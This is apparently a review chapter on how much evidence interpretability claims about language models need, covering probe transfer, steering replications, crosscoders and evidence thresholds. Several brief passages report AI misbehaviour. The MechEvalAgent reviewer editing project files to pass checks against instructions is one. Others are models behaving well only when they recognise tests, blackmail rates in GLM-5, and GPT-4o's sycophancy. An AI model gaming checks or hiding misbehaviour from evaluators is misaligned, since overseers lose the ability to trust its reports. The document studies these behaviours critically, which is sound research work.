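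The first network had not been trained on digits, so the two networks could not have shared anything learned about digits. The map connecting them only had to match ten groups of activations to ten answers. It succeeded even when Smith and colleagues replaced the first network's activations with ten clusters of random noise. So when a map is trained on labels for a concept, its success is weak evidence that both models represent that concept.

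Maps fitted on neutral text without labels avoid this problem, but their accuracy on that text is a poor guide to whether they preserve a concept. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) compared several kinds of map between six models from four families. When fitted on 20,000 sentences, the flexible maps explained 58–66% of the variation in neutral text, while a rescaled rotation explained 41%. Probes transferred between models still worked best with the rotation. Flexible maps gain accuracy partly by shrinking directions that vary little in neutral text, and a concept may depend on those directions.

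Successful transfer also doesn't show that the two models use matching directions. On a set of mathematics problems, transferred probes kept about 95% of the advantage over chance, although their cosine similarity with the target model's own probes was only about 0.13, which is well above chance but far from a match.

*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) sets a useful standard for transferred steering directions. It compares each one with controls of the same length: a random direction, a perpendicular direction, and a direction from the wrong layer or source. The transferred direction counts as specific only if every control has less than half its effect.

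Some concepts need new labels in each model because two models can react differently to the same prompt. Alpman and Altun built probes to predict sycophancy, defined here as a model changing its answer to agree with a user. The AUROC of one kind of probe fell from 0.78 on the model it was trained on to 0.71 after transfer to another model, and that of another kind fell from 0.82 to 0.62. Alpman and Altun attribute part of the drop to disagreement between the models' labels rather than to a failure to find the right direction.

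### Retesting published methods on 36 models

Most steering studies use only a few models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) retested three published methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

Two of the methods compress worked examples into a vector. A prompt might give "hot, cold" and "tall, short" before asking for the opposite of another word. A *function vector* is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on such prompts, while a *task vector* is a copy of a layer's whole activation. Inserting either vector should make the model give opposites without seeing any examples. The table shows how often this recovered a given share of the model's accuracy with five examples, across 11 tasks.

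| Method | At least half the accuracy | At least 90% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, original settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 52% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 35% |

These figures are generous because they use the best layer for each combination of model and task. Searching for better settings raised the function vectors' success rate at the 90% mark from 20% to 52%, so a suitable vector often existed even when the original settings failed. But a wide search also makes lucky successes more likely, so a fair replication still needs to choose its settings on separate examples from those used for testing.

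The third method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more truthful by comparing the final layer's predictions with those of an earlier layer. Its results show that an effect can depend on the model family, although DoLa isn't a direction. The original study tested only Llama 1 models. In the retest, DoLa raised Llama 1 7B's accuracy on a truthfulness test from 26% to 32% and Pythia 6.9B's from 23% to 26%. It left five of the other eight models unchanged and made three worse.

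Da Silva and colleagues looked for design differences that would predict these failures and found no clear pattern. Results also varied between models in the sign-error study, where subtracting the direction worked well in Llama and hardly at all in Phi-4.

An effect can also recur in another model but be stronger or weaker there. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) found that steering towards English helped smaller models more. The paper suggests that larger models may have less room to improve, or that their activations may be less linear. A replication should therefore report the size of the effect in every model, as well as whether the effect recurred.

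### Why ten models are not ten independent tests

If a sentiment direction passes the same test in ten public language models, the ten results are not fully independent. Nearly all such models are transformers, and their developers train them on much of the same public web text. Some models, including Google's Gemma 2 9B, are also trained on another model's outputs, a method called distillation, which can transfer a quirk from one model to the other. Testing every model on the same texts makes the results even less independent. If the favourable reviews all contain emotive words, a direction that only detects those words will pass in all ten models.

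A standard formula shows how much this can matter. If the results of any two models have a correlation of ρ, the average over *n* models is only as precise as an average over

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, this is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. With a correlation of 0.1, it is about 5.3. The true correlation is usually unknown, but one model from each of five families will generally be more informative than five sizes of Llama.

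Studies of transfer between models have another source of dependence. Six models form 30 ordered pairs, but each model belongs to ten of them, so one unusual model can affect a third of the results. Alpman and Altun therefore computed confidence intervals by resampling models instead of treating the pairs as independent. They also repeated the analysis leaving out one model or one family at a time, and their main comparisons held up.

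Models may agree because they are all learning about the same world. According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, networks converge on a common representation as they become more capable, even when their training data differ. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* provides some evidence of shared structure. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) studied how context shifts a concept's activation in six model families, and found that shifts in one model predict those in others better than chance.

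But whether larger models are more alike depends on how researchers measure similarity. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) describe a correction for chance that changed the trend with size among Llama 1 models from 0.68 to −0.85 when they compared the best-matching layers. When they compared fixed layers, the correction did not change the trend's sign. Convergence is therefore too uncertain to justify testing a claim in fewer families.

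### From a base model to its chat version

Developers make a chat model by training a base model further on conversations and feedback. The two versions normally have the same width and the same numbering of neurons, so a researcher can test one direction in both without mapping one model's activations to the other's. If the direction works in both, that is only weak evidence of generality, for the same reason that a match between two checkpoints of one run is weak evidence. If it works in only one, chat training changed something. In the tests by Da Silva and colleagues, function vectors worked better on average in chat models, while task vectors worked worse.

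Showing that a feature exists *only* in the chat model is harder, because it requires evidence that the base model lacks it. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder for such comparisons, a sparse autoencoder trained jointly on both models' activations. Each of its features has one direction for the base model and another for the chat model. If the base direction shrinks to zero length, the feature looks exclusive to the chat model.

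Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, repeated the method on Gemma 2 2B and found 3,176 apparently chat-only features, most of which were not specific to the chat model. The usual training objective penalises the length of each feature's direction in each model, which can shrink a weak direction to zero. In a simplified case, a feature has strength *s* in a model, and training sets the length *d* to minimise (*s* − *d*)² + 0.4*d*. The best length is *s* − 0.2, or zero if that is negative. A feature with strength 1.0 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model therefore gets lengths of 0.8 and zero, so it appears to be chat-only although the base model has it too.

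The objective can also go wrong when the base model represents the same concept with a different combination of features. The crosscoder then has one feature that seems exclusive to the chat model and others that represent the same content in the base model.

Minder and colleagues tested for both errors by measuring how well each supposedly chat-only feature could help reconstruct the base model's activations. A feature exclusive to the chat model should hardly help. They then trained a crosscoder that keeps a limited number of the most active features instead of penalising length, and most of its chat-only features passed this test.

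They also tested whether these features affect the chat model's predictions. They took the 3,176 features that looked most chat-specific in the new crosscoder and split them into a more chat-specific half and a less chat-specific half. They added each half separately to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. Near the start of a response, the more chat-specific half reduced the difference from the chat model's normal predictions by 50%, compared with 6% for the other half. However, this method doesn't show whether a concept was learned in chat training or is an old one that has started responding to different inputs.

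Researchers have found a direction linked to refusal in many chat models, but it is not the only one. Minder and colleagues found several refusal-related features that respond to different kinds of request.

### Closed models and updates

All these tests require access to activations, so outsiders can't repeat a finding about a closed model such as Claude or GPT. They can repeat the method on public models, as Minder and colleagues did with crosscoders and the UK AI Security Institute did with steering against evaluation awareness. This can reveal a flaw in the method, but a different result in Gemma or GLM-5 doesn't show that the original finding about Claude was wrong.

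Closed checkpoints can also become unavailable. Da Silva and colleagues used only the multiple-choice version of a truthfulness test because the open-ended version relied on a GPT-3-based scorer that OpenAI no longer offered.

Developers also have to retest when they update a model. According to Alpman and Altun, training a new probe on the updated model takes little compute and is usually better than reusing the old one, provided the labelled texts are still available. Developers also need to check the threshold for raising an alarm. When Alpman and Altun set it to give 5% false alarms on harmless prompts from one dataset, reused probes gave 31% on harmless prompts from another, and probes trained on the target models themselves gave 27%.

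If a developer keeps the procedure, the labelled texts and the passing thresholds, it can rerun the whole test for each release. Published claims about a closed model should name the exact version tested, since a product name such as "Claude" covers many checkpoints.

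## Deciding how much evidence a claim needs

Very few claims need every test described so far. A researcher can report a curious direction in one model on little evidence if the wording is modest, but a company that relies on the same direction to catch deception needs much more. The field has no agreed standard for either case. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) says that researchers are still working out what good practice is. The table therefore draws on the cases above and is not an official rule. Most of its examples concern a sentiment direction.

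| Claim | Tests | Repetitions | Wording the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory observation | New data from the same source; one suitable null model; a count of the candidates searched | None | "In Llama 3.1 8B, favourable reviews score higher on this direction, the best of 192 we tried." |
| Claim about one model | A prediction fixed in advance; at least 19 null copies or control directions; test sets that reverse the likeliest confounds; ablation or patching that changes the model's own output | New seeds and new texts for the probe or SAE | "Llama 3.1 8B uses this direction when it labels reviews of films, restaurants and appliances." |
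| Claim about a class of models | The one-model tests in every model, with settings chosen on separate examples | Several seeds where public sets exist; one model from each of at least five families; the size of the effect in each | "The same recipe found such a direction in all five chat models we tested, from five developers." |
| Claim behind a safety decision | The one-model tests on the exact version in use; realistic and hostile inputs; rates of misses and false alarms at a fixed threshold; a comparison with simpler methods | A rerun by outsiders; a new test after every update | "In version 2.1, this probe caught 290 of 300 known lies, with false alarms on 1% of ordinary responses." |

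The wording in the third row names the models because, as with five seeds, five successes don't rule out frequent failures elsewhere.

The fourth row doesn't include everything in the third. A developer who monitors one deployed model doesn't need to know whether other model families have the same direction, but does need to know how often the probe fails on rare or hostile inputs. By the formula used for seeds, the probe must go through 299 independent test cases without a miss to bring the 95% upper bound on its miss rate down to 1%.

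False alarms matter too. Suppose 100 of a million responses are deceptive, and the probe flags all of them but also 1% of the honest ones. Only 100 of its roughly 10,100 alarms, about 1%, would be genuine.

The last column follows the rule in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) that each kind of evidence supports only its own kind of claim. The paper's example is a chat model's refusal of harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusals from a layer's activations, a researcher may write that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the layer's activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may report that effect for the conditions tested. That result doesn't show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get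 round refusals).

### Applying the table to a valence axis

A study from August 2026 makes a good worked case because its claims are broad and its methods are clear. Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, describes a "valence axis", a direction that tracks how positive or negative a text feels. The recipe has four steps:

1. Write about 50 short paragraphs for each of nine categories: anger, disgust, fear, sadness, amusement, joy, inspiration, tenderness and neutral.
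2. Run them through a language model and record one layer's activation at the last token.
3. Average the activations within each category.
4. Find the direction along which the nine averages differ most (their first principal component).

For example, if the averages for joy, neutral and sadness were (3, 1), (0, 0) and (−3, −1), the direction would be (3, 1), rescaled to length 1. The recipe itself uses no labels for "positive" and "negative".

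In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the axis separated favourable from unfavourable film-review sentences in the SST-2 dataset with an AUROC of 0.772. A probe trained on 6,920 labelled sentences reached 0.828. Radwan describes this as 93% of the labelled probe's performance, but guessing scores 0.5, so the axis achieves 83% of the probe's advantage over guessing (0.272/0.328). That is a good result for a direction built from an entirely different kind of text.

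To test whether the axis matters, Radwan ablated it at every layer and token in three models from two families. As a control, Radwan removed three random directions of equal length from each model in the same way. In a separate experiment, Radwan steered the models along the axis and measured the correlation between steering strength and the sentiment of the output.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy without the axis | Average change without a random direction | Steering correlation |
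|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 88.0% | 82.5% | −0.15 points | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.4% | 68.6% | −0.88 points | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 50.5% | −0.08 points | About 0 |

With three controls, the smallest possible *p*-value for one model is 1/4. The axis did more damage than every control in all three models, which would happen by chance one time in 64 if the models were independent. The gaps are also large, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But Radwan's figure of 196 standard deviations for Qwen3-8B means little, because a standard deviation estimated from three numbers can easily be several times too small. Matching the controls to the axis in length has no effect here, since ablation removes the same component however long the vector is. As with the sentiment direction in Pythia, the controls should instead match the axis in how much variation they remove.

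A more serious problem is that the accuracies come from a separate classifier, which Radwan trained on the intact model's activations, rather than from the models' own answers. Removing part of a classifier's input can lower its accuracy even if the language model never uses that part.

The ablation also sets each score on the axis to zero instead of its average, which can make a classifier with a fixed threshold fail. Suppose the classifier adds a sentence's score on the axis to its score on another direction, and labels the sentence favourable if the total is above 5. A favourable sentence scores 5.5 on the axis and 1 on the other direction, and an unfavourable one scores 4.5 and −1. With the axis scores set to zero, the totals are 1 and −1, so both sentences are labelled unfavourable, although the other direction still separates them. With the axis scores set to their average of 5, the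 totals are 6 and 4, and both labels are correct. A shift like this could partly explain Qwen3-8B's drop to 50.5%, which is close to guessing.

The steering results add to this worry. Of the three models, Radwan could steer only Llama, where ablation had its smallest effect. Ablation had its largest effect in Qwen3-8B, where steering did nothing. Across eight models, steering worked in the four from the Llama and Mistral families and failed in the other four, which included Qwen and Gemma models.

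The choice of layer raises further doubts. Radwan chose each model's layer using labelled sentences from the same SST-2 development set later used to score the ablations, so the full procedure isn't label-free. For Qwen3-8B, the search picked block 31, but the ablation used the axis from block 23. The paper lists both blocks as 86% of the way through the network, but they can't both be at that depth.

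Radwan also built separate axes for images, sounds and recordings of brain activity, using labels for the brain recordings. The AUROC figures show that each axis works on its own kind of data, but they add no evidence that a simple classifier trained on one kind transfers to the others, even though it seemed to. The classifier only multiplies a score by one number and adds another, which can't change the ranking of the scores except by reversing it, and AUROC depends only on ranking. Images therefore have an AUROC of about 0.96 whichever kind of data the classifier was trained on.

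The study reports no preregistration, no comparison with a random-weight language model, no test on negated sentences, no patching, and no repeat with new paragraphs. Most of these would take little compute, since computing the axis for Llama takes about two minutes on one GPU.

Radwan can claim that a direction computed from emotional paragraphs separates favourable from unfavourable film-review sentences in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B. Radwan can also claim that removing such a direction hurts a separate classifier in three models, and that adding it shifts the sentiment of text from Llama and Mistral models. This evidence is more than an exploratory observation needs, but it doesn't show that any of these models uses the direction to classify sentiment. The abstract's phrase "mechanistically active" is therefore too strong for the ablation result. Radwan is more careful elsewhere, and denies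 that the direction is the only cause of sentiment classification. Radwan also reports seven tests on other kinds of concept in which the method did no better than chance, or barely better.

### How strict to be

Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat every explanation of a network as a statistical estimate, with a null model, a margin of error and a stated scope. They argue that several incompatible explanations often fit a network equally well, so reporting only one makes an arbitrary choice look like a discovery. Asking fewer questions of the network can't fix this, because every explanation that fitted before will still fit, and others may fit too.

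These demands would slow some research, but less than one might expect. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work and point out that some controls, such as randomly rotating a layer's activations, require no retraining and at most one extra run of the model. A deeper limitation is that a statistically rigorous test can still address the wrong question. With 1,000 random directions instead of three, Radwan's ablation would have measured the damage to the classifier more convincingly, but it still wouldn't have measured the model's own judgements. Lin and Liu offer a partial remedy from economics, where researchers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. Economists still disagree about causes, but critics can test the stated assumptions.

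Google DeepMind's interpretability team prefers to judge research by whether it helps with a task. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team says it spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations, without knowing how accurate they had to be to be useful. It learned more from concrete tasks. For example, its prediction that probes built on SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar data turned out to be mostly false. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues similarly propose judging a finding by whether it enables concrete decisions outside interpretability research.

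The team's main example of success is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, but rose to about 8% when researchers subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness. Méloux and colleagues reply that a test of usefulness can also produce spurious findings, or "dead salmons", if it has no null model. The bookshelf vector that changed GLM-5's rate of blackmail illustrates this risk. The 8% result is useful whatever the vector represents, because it shows that the model could still misbehave in those tests. But control vectors are needed to support the explanation that Claude had been behaving well *because* it recognised the tests.

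Success on a task can also mislead if the task is a poor substitute for the real goal. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly endorses the team's approach, singles out this risk. The team also accepts a falsifiable prediction about a model as a legitimate task, so its position is closer to that of Méloux and colleagues than it seems from the slogans.

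*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* makes the opposite complaint, that a fix may stop working without warning if no one knows why it works. It calls for stricter measures of understanding, though it acknowledges that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest ones. A commenter replies that complete understanding is unattainable because a researcher would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere in the model. For a claim about a single direction, the practical compromise is to state the conditions tested and look for failures just outside them.

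Other critics doubt that small components can explain much. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, compare a large model to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracking individual molecules. Their best argument is that a current model's weights take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out almost everything, including the unusual cases where the risks often lie. They also note that models often behave much the same after entire layers are removed, which suggests that studying individual parts reveals little. They would rather study patterns across many neurons, an approach Hendrycks has helped develop.

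This argument counts against single neurons more than against directions, but directions have failed in similar ways. Truth probes failed on negated statements, and steering vectors often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual examples. Some single-neuron results have also held up better than the argument predicts, such as the finding that roughly 200 neurons were enough for subject-verb agreement in Llama. Potts (2025) adds in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists study despite the difficulty. A claim about one direction can also be true and useful without explaining the whole model, as long as its wording allows for exceptions.

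The point about unusual cases is harder to answer for safety decisions, and Potts concedes a good deal. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, OpenAI found the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as is publicly known, no analysis of its activations was involved. If his own livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, Potts would rely mainly on large teams trying to make it misbehave, and would treat interpretability as a long-term investment. A developer who follows this advice would use a probe to support behavioural tests, so that a failed probe alone wouldn't let a dangerous model through.

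### Checking by outsiders

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability could become a richer way of evaluating models if people trusted it. Reviewers can't establish that trust by reading papers alone, because many mistakes are visible only in the code.

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI system called MechEvalAgent to check the code as well. It compares a project's claims with its evidence, reruns the experiments, and tests whether the findings extend to a new model or new data. They tried it on 30 interpretability projects, of which 10 were human-written code repositories and 20 were produced by AI agents. Human experts assessed the same projects with the same checklists.

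MechEvalAgent agreed with the experts on 81% to 89% of judgements, depending on the type of check. It caught 67 of the 87 failures that the experts found, and flagged 51 more. When Bai and colleagues removed its access to the code or its ability to run the code, agreement fell to about 45% on average. In one project, the reported correlation was 0.66, but the rerun gave 0.72 because the original code had used only the first 20 examples, which was not disclosed. In another, ablating a supposedly important circuit did 0.73 times as much damage as ablating random components.

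More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, but a failure could be as minor as a missing software package or repeated code. Code quality checks failed 60% of the time on average, while checks on whether a rerun matched the original failed only 13% of the time. AI agents did most of the projects, so these figures don't estimate how often published papers fail.

The evaluation has weaknesses. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and each project had only one expert reviewer. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, despite being told not to. Its speed is still an advantage. It usually took under 30 minutes for an AI-generated project and about an hour for a human-written one, while the experts took 2.2 hours on average.

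Rerunning code mainly catches errors in carrying out a design. A rerun of Radwan's ablation might reproduce the 37-point drop exactly, but somebody would still have to notice that the accuracy is that of a separate classifier.

In a paper at the ACL language-processing conference in July 2026, Lan and colleagues call for criticism of this kind to continue after publication. They describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same neural network mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and small corrections at any time, and turn the lessons into guidelines that anyone can challenge.

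The platform would also record which assumptions each claim depends on and warn users if one turns out to be false. For example, Lin and Liu describe a finding that about a third of the features in a large SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. Given that result, the platform would have flagged every paper that assumed an SAE recovers a model's one true set of features.

Lan and colleagues stress that passing a checklist should not count as proof of quality, because it can give a false sense of rigour. They also acknowledge that the platform has no users yet. Checking other people's work brings little prestige, so they suggest public profiles that credit researchers for reviews and partial replications. No one has tested whether this would attract enough reviewers. Authors can make outside checks easier by publishing their code, data and frozen predictions together.
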